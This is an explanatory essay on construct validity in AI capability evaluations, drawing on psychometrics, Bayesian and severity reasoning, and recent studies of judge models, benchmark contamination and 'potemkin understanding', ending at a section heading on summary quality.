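# Construct validity of AI capability evaluations: whether a perfect score would show the claimed capability

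## What an evaluation measures and what it claims to measure

An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used as evidence of what an AI system can do. The score measures performance on those tasks, but people usually cite it to support a much broader claim, such as that the system can summarise, reason or write code. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that broader claim. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and intelligence. AI researchers have borrowed it because language models now score highly on many tests while people still disagree about what the scores mean.

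Summarisation shows the difficulty because a summary has no answer key. In the Beyond Transcription Challenge, a recent competition, teams built systems that turn conversations between doctors and patients into written notes. The organisers' software split each note into single factual claims, which were checked by a judge model (a language model that scores the output of other systems), Gemma 4 31B. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), a team from TalTech, a university in Tallinn, reports that its entry in the heavyweight track scored 4.80 out of 5 for faithfulness (how far the source supports everything in the summary) and 4.50 for coverage (how much of the source's important content the summary includes). The judge model flagged 0.08% of the claims as hallucinated (invented).

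Suppose that the developer of such a system announces that it "summarises well". This claim goes well beyond the marks. It covers conversations that nobody tested, and it assumes that a 4.80 from Gemma means roughly what a doctor would mean by "faithful" and that the scales cover everything a doctor wants from a note. The TalTech team was more careful. It compared the judge model's faithfulness marks with the competition's ranking measure, which matches keywords and entities with reference notes, and found that the two ranked the 21 judged submissions in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is identical order). It then pointed out that agreement on single notes might be weaker, and that a language model had written the reference notes too. The two measures could therefore agree partly because they share a fault.

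### Phenomenon, task, metric and claim

Separating an evaluation into its parts helps locate the weak point in a claim like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses four parts: the phenomenon to be measured, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores performance on the task, and the claim that the score supports. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that a tester has to infer from performance. In AI evaluation, the construct is usually a capability, meaning what a system can do across a range of cases rather than what it did on the test items.

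The table compares the doctors' notes with GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school maths word problems that became a standard test of language models.

| Part | Doctors' notes | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Summarising a medical conversation | Multi-step mathematical reasoning |
| Task | Write a note from a conversation | Give short answers to maths word problems |
| Metric | Judge model's marks from 1 to 5 | Exact match with the correct answer |
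| Claim | "The system summarises well" | "The model can reason mathematically" |

GSM8K also has a gap between the task and the phenomenon, although it looks much safer because each answer is clearly right or wrong. The GSM8K paper attributes the problems' difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they also require arithmetic, which is why the researchers gave their own model a calculator. A model can therefore fail because it can't do long multiplication. It can also succeed because the problem, or something close to it, was in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Scores dropped significantly on a fresh set of similar questions written by a different group. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, and they ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical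 reasoning in general.

The same scores are therefore decent evidence for one claim but weak evidence for another. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity, gives an example. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation of the correlation. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The tester then has to look for results that would differ between the two interpretations, for instance by threatening the students with a loss of money instead of a bad mark.

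Nobody can therefore say whether a test is valid until someone has stated a claim. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the use they make of it, not to the test itself. AI researchers often skip the step of stating a claim. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they mostly report results on a benchmark (a published evaluation that others can reuse) as if these were the capability itself. People outside the field generally care whether a model can do maths, rather than how it does on a particular set of maths problems.

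### Too narrow or too broad

Messick names two threats to construct validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct causes differences in score. Messick thinks every assessment has both problems to some degree.

A well-known leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting errors in AI output, illustrates underrepresentation in summarisation. Vectara gives each language model a set of articles to summarise. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard ranks models by the percentage of their summaries that are hallucinations. Vectara also publishes the average summary length and the share of articles each model agreed to summarise, but the hallucination rate does not depend on whether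 a summary includes the main point. In the documentation of the original *hallucination leaderboard*, the maintainers confirm that a program that simply copied text from the source would score 100%. The newer version's instructions limit summaries to a fifth of the article's length, which rules out copying the whole article, but a program that copied only the opening sentence should still score very well.

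This is a problem when someone cites the ranking to show which model summarises best, but not when the ranking is used as a measure of hallucination, which is what Vectara calls it.

Construct-irrelevant variance often enters through surface features such as length, fluency or formatting, which can change without any change in the skill being measured. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collects earlier findings on judge models, including that they prefer longer responses and may overlook factual errors. Inserting even a short phrase such as "informative" into the text under evaluation can sway the result. If a judge prefers longer responses, a developer can raise a system's ranking by making it write more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments on people who work with AI help, where the tool may raise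 their scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving their skill.

Messick divides this threat into two kinds, according to the direction of the error. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when a stray clue in the question gives away the answer or a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Contamination of GSM8K inflates a language model's scores in the same way. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low. For example, a history exam may use such hard language that poor readers fail it. Most of the trouble with AI evaluations comes from easiness, because it allows shortcuts, which are ways to earn the score without the claimed capability. But difficulty also occurs, and a developer who looks only for inflated scores will miss it.

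Both threats bear on the current dispute about whether language models have solved summarisation. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) trace the view that summarisation is solved to studies in which people or judge models preferred machine summaries overall, or found fewer hallucinations in them. They suspect that a single overall verdict mixes up smooth prose with content, so they had crowd workers rate summaries by five leading models and a human writer on a separate five-point scale for each quality. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence.

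The separate scales show something that a single score would hide, but they explain the earlier studies less well than they first seem to. The same crowd workers also ranked the summaries by overall quality, and they preferred the human version to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. If overall verdicts reward polish over substance, the models should have done better on that ranking. Differences in the documents or the reference summaries probably account for some of the disagreement. The models also date from early 2026, so the gaps may have changed since then.

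What counts as irrelevant is also open to argument. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that an American teachers' association had put into its standards. Similarly, fluency is irrelevant to the claim that a system's summaries are faithful, but it is part of what a test should measure if the claim is that busy people can read the summaries quickly.

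### Why consistent scores are not enough

An evaluation can give the same result every time without measuring the claimed capability. This consistency is called reliability, and people often cite it to defend an evaluation. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly reliable, but its reading doesn't depend on the temperature, even on days when it happens to be correct.

Statistics How To's *Reliability and Validity in Research* uses a milder example, a thermometer that is always one degree off. Such a thermometer still reads higher in a warm room than in a cold one. Similarly, a judge model that scores every system half a point too high will still rank them correctly, although its 4.80 is inflated. A judge model that gives 5 to anything fluent is closer to a thermometer stuck at one reading, at least now that nearly every system writes fluently.

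In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score summaries from SummEval. This collection contains 1,600 machine-written news summaries, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues computed each score by averaging the marks from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and rounding the result. This procedure is deterministic, so the same summary with the same instructions always gets the same score.

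They then compared the marks with the experts' ratings on 320 summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was between 0.480 and 0.639 on three criteria, which is moderate agreement, but on fluency it was −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen. The scoring procedure was as repeatable as possible, yet its fluency marks disagreed systematically with the experts' ratings.

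Haldar and colleagues think that their own instructions may be partly to blame for the models' disagreement with the experts on fluency. They had told the models to look for formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is entirely in lower case. If they are right, this is a case of construct-irrelevant difficulty, since missing capitals have little bearing on whether a sentence is well formed. But the instructions can't fully explain the disagreement, because crowd workers who had rated the summaries disagreed with the experts on fluency about as badly (−0.39). The definition of fluency also varies between studies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) compares studies that used judge models on SummEval and finds that they do not always keep the definitions given to the original raters. One study asked only for a rating from one star ("disfluency") to five ("perfect fluency").

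An evaluation needs to be reliable, because a score that varies widely from run to run cannot track a capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability "necessary but insufficient", because a benchmark can repeatedly return the same score while leaving out much of the construct.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists have names for the kinds of evidence that can connect a score to a construct, and AI researchers now use them as well:

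- Face validity is whether a test looks, at first sight, like a measure of the construct.
- Content validity is whether the tasks cover everything important in the construct, or only the part that is easy to measure.
- Convergent validity is whether scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity is whether scores correlate less strongly with measures of different constructs.
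- Criterion validity is whether the score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as how often a doctor has to correct the notes.

Sources group these kinds of evidence slightly differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates criterion validity from convergent and discriminant evidence, as the list does, while Bean and colleagues group all three as questions of correlation. The older literature treated them as alternative types of validity, from which a tester could pick one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits Messick with merging them into a single concept, so that each kind of evidence now counts for or against the same interpretation of the score.

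Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to achieve and the weakest evidence that a test measures what it claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a rising column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. People came to trust the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt, different observers got the same number, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why the thermometer worked. AI evaluations tend to have face validity but lack these other kinds of support. A request to summarise a news article looks exactly like a test of summarising, which can discourage people from asking for further evidence.

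### How often researchers check

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark developers attend to these issues. They started with 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. For each remaining article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the definition of the phenomenon, the tasks, the metric and the claims.

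Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that others use the term differently or that no clear definition exists ("harmlessness" is one example). Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the others readers have little way to tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Nearly every article had at least one weakness, and the review ends with eight recommendations for improvement.

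These are the best figures available on current practice, but they are softer than the decimal places suggest. For most articles a single reviewer answered the questions. To check consistency, two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and across 30 questions they agreed 68.1% of the time. Bean and colleagues also report a Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

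κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing at random gives 0 on average. The mean was 0.524, which is usually considered moderate agreement.

The headline figures come from some of the questions on which the reviewers agreed least. The two reviewers agreed on whether an article defines its phenomenon in 53.66% of cases, which for a yes-or-no question gives a kappa of 2 × 0.5366 − 1, or 0.073. Two people who each said yes to 78% of articles at random would agree more often, about 66% of the time. Kappa was 0.317 for whether a definition is contested and 0.305 for whether an article argues for its validity. It is also unclear whether more definitions are contested or agreed. The appendix lists 225 phenomena as contested and 203 as agreed, but these counts apparently include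 articles without an explicit definition. Whether an article "defines its phenomenon" is evidently a construct too, and a hard one to measure. It seems safe to conclude that most articles give some sort of definition and that a large share of the definitions are open to dispute. The 16.0% for statistical tests has no published agreement figure, but it is probably more reliable because the question is more factual.

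The choice of articles also limits the review's findings. The automatic filter used only titles and abstracts, and in a trial on 50 articles it wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review. The review does not cover benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, benchmarks from specialised venues, or anything after 2024. Only 17.1% of the articles used a judge model, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, so the figures describe tests like GSM8K much better than they describe tests of summarising.

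In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities, and compared the rankings. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label. The labels may mark no real difference in what the tests measure, or the agreement may come from model size. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, which alone could make good tests of two separate capabilities rank the models in much the same order. Kearns found that a single factor, which seemed to stand for model size, dominated a standard analysis of benchmark scores.

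## What a perfect score would and would not show

Suppose a system for writing doctors' notes scores a perfect 5 for both faithfulness and coverage. Those scores describe its performance, but the claim that it can summarise medical conversations is about a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, who say a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". No finite test can establish this directly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of a capability is an inference that already assumes some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

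### How much a pass is worth

The inference can fail even if every mark is correct, because a system without the skill might have earned the same marks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let C be the claim that the system has the capability, and let "pass" stand for the perfect score:

P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) / [P(pass | C) × P(C) + P(pass | not C) × P(not C)]

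Suppose the developer puts P(C), the probability that the claim is true, at 50% before the test. A system with the skill would get a perfect score 95% of the time, and a system without it would get one 50% of the time. A perfect score then raises the probability of the claim to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25), or 66%. If a system without the skill would get a perfect score only 5% of the time, the same result raises the probability to 95%.

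The two results differ because the likelihood ratio, P(pass | C) divided by P(pass | not C), is 1.9 in the first case and 19 in the second. Raising P(pass | C) hardly helps. If the developer fixed every ambiguous question, so that skilled systems always passed, the 66% would rise only to 67%. The probability given to the claim before the test matters more. Someone who started at 10% should end up at 17% if the system passes the weaker test and 68% if it passes the stronger one.

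The chance of passing a test without the skill can be even higher than 50%. A program that copied its source would be certain to pass on Vectara's original leaderboard. So if the rival explanation is that the system copies, the likelihood ratio is at most 1, and the score is no evidence that the system can summarise.

Adding more test items doesn't necessarily help much either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from safety testing, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs. It compares the hypothesis that a system produces harm in 0.1% of trials with the hypothesis that it does so in 0.05%. The chance of seeing no harm in 520 trials is 59% under the first hypothesis and 77% under the second. Seeing no harm therefore favours the second hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.3, which would raise its probability from 50% to 56%. A perfect record on 520 medical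 notes would be equally weak evidence that a system invents something in one note in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers weighed the evidence for a claim that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. For each body of evidence, they considered whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish numbers, partly because the likelihoods were highly subjective and partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. Passing two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would raise a 50% probability to 78%, but if one shortcut gets a system through both tests, the second pass adds almost nothing to the 66% reached after the first.

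### Severe tests

In *Sensitivity and Severity*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without prior probabilities. By her minimal requirement, there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has happened that could have exposed its flaws. A claim is supported to the extent that it passes a test that probably would have found flaws if they were there. Mayo calls that probability the severity of the test. In the example above, the weaker test has a severity of 50% and the stronger one 95%, whatever the developer believed beforehand.

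The two approaches disagree about claims that are probable but untested. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes the goal of well-tested claims from the goal of highly probable ones. Mayo's example is a ticket in a fair lottery with a million entries. It will almost certainly lose, but nobody has done anything to distinguish it from the winning ticket, so the claim that it will lose has passed no severe test. Similarly, a developer might reason that most recent language models write decent summaries, so a new one probably does too. This may well be true, and even a sensible basis for a decision, but it isn't a finding about the new model.

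Severity also depends on how the developer arrived at the result. Mayo discusses a clinical trial in which a drug showed no significant benefit on ten outcomes. The investigator then searched until he found a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit. The data fit his new hypothesis because he had chosen it to match them. AI developers can do the same with benchmarks. If a system without the skill has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and its developer reports only the passes, there is about a 40% chance of having at least one to report.

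Mayo objects that a likelihood ratio computed from the reported test alone would miss this. A Bayesian can reply that the evidence is "at least one pass in ten tests", which has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and raises a 50% probability to 71% rather than 95%. This reply works only if the developer discloses the other nine tests.

The phrase "without the skill" is a problem for both approaches because it covers programs that guess, copy, have memorised the test items or write fluently without saying anything, each with its own chance of passing. *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) suggests that evidence has to rule out the relevant errors, meaning those that could easily have happened. When a modern language model gets full marks on summaries, it could easily have done so by writing smooth prose that a judge model overrates, but hardly by guessing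 at random. Reporting that the system beat random guessing therefore doesn't rule out the relevant error.

### Tests made for people

Language models take many exams written for people, including bar exams and school maths papers. These exams test people well partly because examiners know the mistakes people tend to make. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a formal condition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

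They take X to be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples of a haiku. An interpretation f marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

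A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l the set that language models might hold. The same questions are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do. Otherwise a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

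The condition is stronger than strictly necessary. The exam would still work if models had misunderstandings that no person has ever had, as long as each misunderstanding produced at least one wrong answer in S. But examiners have little experience of how models go wrong, so they can't easily write questions that guarantee this.

To see how often the condition fails, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define the concept, which served as the keystone, and then classify examples, generate an example under constraints and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. GPT-4o correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme as one in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When the researchers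 checked, it also correctly classified the two words as not rhyming.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing between two answers would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

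A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates, to roughly 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, treating generation and editing as doubled too. This looks like a mistake, because the caption in the original paper mentions scaling only for classification. The standard errors also support this reading. An error rate of 40% on about 220 generated examples has a standard error of 0.03, which matches the published value, while a 20% rate doubled to 40% would have a standard error above 0.05.

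The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The study also had no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but nobody knows what share of people who can define "strict dominance" would fail to construct a case of it. The researchers did simulate larger keystone sets, which added several correct classifications to the definition, and found that models passing these did only modestly better on ten further questions. This partly answers the objection about definitions, but not the one about the missing human baseline.

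Two further experiments in the paper agree less well than one would expect if both measured a lack of understanding. In one, each model judged whether examples it had generated really were examples, which gave an "incoherence" score. In the other, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers, which gave a second potemkin rate. The two models with the highest incoherence, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were among the three with the lowest potemkin rates on this second measure, though with nine models that could be chance.

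These models are old and their exact rates no longer matter much, but newer models still show a gap between explaining and applying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, and a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition but 27.5% on application. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models had to work out an invented law of decay and then calculate with it. All 15 trials failed. In eight of them the model did not find the law, so the zero pass rate overstates this gap. In a typical failure after that stage, the model named the law correctly but then calculated with ordinary physics.

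A model that can list the qualities of a good summary may still write a bad one, so an evaluation of summarisation should make the model write summaries. It is less clear whether a model that summarises one kind of text well can also summarise another. People who can summarise a news article can usually make a reasonable attempt at summarising a meeting, but we shouldn't assume the same of a model without testing it.

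### Three accounts of validity

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a model either has the correct interpretation or lacks it. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a valid test's scores must reflect anything like that, and their three main answers differ on what must be true for a perfect score to show the claimed capability.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this account, a perfect score on a summarising test would be evidence of the ability to summarise only if it fitted the network. Systems that did well should also do well at, for example, answering questions about a long document, and their scores should have little relation to skills that the theory treats as separate. Confirming varied predictions gives stronger support than confirming many similar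 ones. Even then, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated". Researchers also have to agree on the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test is valid but the first that it isn't.

Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, made the argument from a test's score to its use central to validity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine learning. The researcher states the intended inference, sets out the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The paper writes the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models, A is the assumptions and I is the inference.

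On this account, a benchmark score supports few conclusions by itself. If the test items are independent of the model, sampled at random from some population and numerous enough, the score estimates how the model would do on more items from that population. A perfect score on the doctors' notes would predict high marks from the same judge model on similar conversations. To conclude that the system works in a different clinic, the developer needs evidence that the new conversations resemble the old ones in relevant respects. To conclude that it "summarises well", the developer has to show that the judge model's marks reflect what a doctor would want. To justify letting doctors sign the notes unread, the developer would also need an argument about the consequences of mistakes.

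In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject both approaches as too complicated. They consider a test a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore argue that validity research should study the processes that produce the scores, rather than correlations with other tests. By this definition, marks for the notes would be valid only if something inside the system kept track of what the doctor and patient said, and systems that did this better got higher marks because of it.

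If every system gets a perfect score, there is no variation in scores for the attribute to cause, and none that could correlate with anything else. Both the causal account and the network account of validity then need evidence from weaker systems, or from harder items on which scores differ.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network account is the best of the three for language models. Borsboom's account requires capabilities to exist inside the model, but researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than for reasoning. Kane's account avoids this problem but offers little help in defining "reasoning", and Kane himself accepts that theoretical constructs typically need a network. Cronbach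 and Meehl's network account gives the word a definite meaning without any claim about what is inside the model. It should also be easier to apply to models than to people, since running many benchmarks on one model is easier than testing one person on dozens of constructs.

Borsboom's main objection is that correlations of any size are not enough. Freiesleben replies that if a real causal structure exists, it should produce the correlations, so a good fit is at least necessary. If there is no such structure, a good fit still gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. The objection still seems to hold, at least for language models, because other factors could produce many of the correlations that the network predicts. These include model size, which the studies by Desai and Kearns point to, and a judge model that rewards polish on several tests.

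Another worry is that the best-developed networks describe people. Freiesleben proposes starting from a standard theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning goes together with working memory, and revising it where models differ. This keeps the word "reasoning" close to what readers will take it to mean. But readers will also expect a model that reasons well to fail in the ways people do, and the potemkin experiments give reason to doubt that it will.

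A mismatch between theory and data is also hard to interpret. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the reasoning test may be bad, the memory test may be bad, or the two abilities may not be correlated in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, given how young the field is. That seems a reasonable default, but it lets a researcher protect a favourite theory for a long time by blaming the tests.

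Psychologists disagree about whether to use nomological networks. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends judging theories by how well they explain instead. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that researchers should start following Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use the networks to quantify validity. Few have done so, he says, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

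Freiesleben and Zezulka regard argument-based and causal accounts as complementary. Kane's argument-based approach is probably the most useful place to start, because it requires the developer to write down the claim and shows which assumptions need support. Correlations with other tests and evidence about internal processes can then provide that support.

### If a shortcut always works

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed, whatever method it uses. If a shortcut worked on every case that the claim covers, a system using it would therefore have the capability, and calling its method a "shortcut" would no longer mean anything.

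*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes research on how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither could do the sum alone, but together they give 95. Someone who discovered only the rough estimate might conclude that the model was not really adding. Queloz and Beckmann call this mistake the heuristic exclusion fallacy, because it overlooks that a shortcut can be part of a sound method.

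Their contrasting example is GPT-2, which researchers trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It did so reliably, but partly by using the actors' names, since some appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing a name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the model's classification. Unlike in the addition example, the names help only as long as the same actors keep appearing in the same sort of film.

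Whether a method is a shortcut depends on the claim. Copying sentences from the source avoids inventing facts on any document, so a system that copies has the capability if the claim is only that it "adds nothing unsupported". But copying is a shortcut if the claim is that the system summarises well, because it fails on any document whose main point is spread over several passages.

Nobody can test a system on everything. A shortcut that has worked on every item so far looks exactly like a capability, and nobody can tell from the score where it will stop working. This is the best argument for Borsboom's interest in causes. A researcher who knows that a model relies on actors' names can predict which reviews it will get wrong, which isn't possible from a 95% score alone.

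### What a low score shows

Bad results need as much care as good ones. On the stronger test from earlier, a skilled system fails 5% of the time and an unskilled one 95% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the system has the skill from 50% to 5%. If the test requires an unusual output format that makes skilled systems fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 39%. Mayo makes the same point about severity, arguing that a method that often rejects true claims is a poor one, however good it is at catching false ones.

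Queloz and Beckmann list several reasons a model can fail at a task even when it has the mechanism the task requires. The mechanism may stay inactive, or it may start from a garbled version of the problem. Other mechanisms may outweigh it, as in a study of balancing brackets, where strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The model may also lack the computation to finish because it has to answer at once instead of working through the problem. They make the same argument against the potemkin paper: a model that explains a rhyme scheme and spots its own bad rhyme has some of the relevant ability, and its bad poem doesn't show which of these faults caused the failure.

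Their most detailed case is a small model that researchers trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It sometimes made moves that implied impossible streets, and it did badly when forced to take detours, so the researchers concluded that it had not learned the street map. Queloz and Beckmann, with a colleague, later found an accurate map in the model's internal activity, but the model lost track of where it was on that map when it took unfamiliar routes. Either fault would produce wrong turns, but the difference matters to anyone claiming that such models can't learn maps, or trying to fix this one.

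Often the cause is more mundane, such as a model's settings or the wording of the prompt. In *QSTRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time, GPT-5 used an average of 4,149 tokens (word fragments) per question, while the newer GPT-5.1 used 24. GPT-5.1 was clearly not working through the problems step by step, presumably because of its settings. Comparing the two would partly measure how the testers had configured them. The theory-of-mind gap also shrank when researchers prompted the models differently, although it did not always close.

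*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, turns this concern into criteria. A paper fails on elicitation, meaning the effort to get a model to show what it can do, if it meets any of these conditions:

- It tested the model without worked examples or at default effort, although a stronger set-up for that family of models already existed.
- It tested a model capable of step-by-step reasoning without reporting whether reasoning was on.
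- It tested a model capable of using tools without reporting whether it had any.

A low score from such a paper may be a fair estimate of what a casual user would get, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Cronbach and Meehl gave test developers similar advice in 1955. They said a disappointing result may mean that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. A developer who finds a specific fault in the procedure, they advised, should rerun the study properly before reporting anything.

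## Stating the claim: what counts as a good summary

The claim that a system "summarises well" is hard to refute. If its notes leave out a drug, the developer can reply that they were meant to be brief, and if they run to three pages, the developer can reply that they were meant to be complete. Anyone testing such a system has to start by writing down a claim that some possible result would contradict.

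### From a slogan to a testable claim

The computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, rejected the idea of a general-purpose summary. What a summary should be like depends on what people want it for as well as on the source, so it is "impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for". Sparck Jones listed three groups of things to specify:

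- Input factors describe the source: its length, structure and genre, how specialised its subject is, and whether there is one document or several.
- Purpose factors cover who will read the summary, in what situation, and what for. A reader may want to replace the source, preview it or refresh a memory of it.
- Output factors describe the summary: how much of the source it covers, whether it is running text or has headings, and whether it reports what the source says or only what it is about.

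A testable claim also needs a length limit and a tolerated error rate. For the doctors' notes, the claim might be that the system turns a transcript of a routine appointment of up to 20 minutes into a note of at most 250 words from which another doctor could take over the patient's care. Fewer than 1% of the notes would give a wrong drug or dose, and fewer than 5% would leave out a symptom, decision or follow-up that the second doctor needs.

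This claim could easily turn out false, and a tester can use it to work out how many notes to check. If 1% of notes had a wrong drug or dose, a random sample of 50 would contain no such error 61% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence for the claim. A sample of 300 would contain none only 5% of the time. The TalTech system's average faithfulness mark of 4.80 can't show whether the claim is true, because an average doesn't distinguish many notes with trivial slips from a few with dangerous ones.

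The most direct test is whether the second doctor makes the same decisions from the note as from the transcript. Sparck Jones proposed this kind of test for summaries of book reviews, which librarians would use to decide what to buy. Checking that the summaries include the publication details is easy but shows little. Checking that librarians make the same purchases as they would after reading the full reviews is much more informative, but it could require a large study because price and other factors also affect what librarians buy.

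### Dimensions of quality

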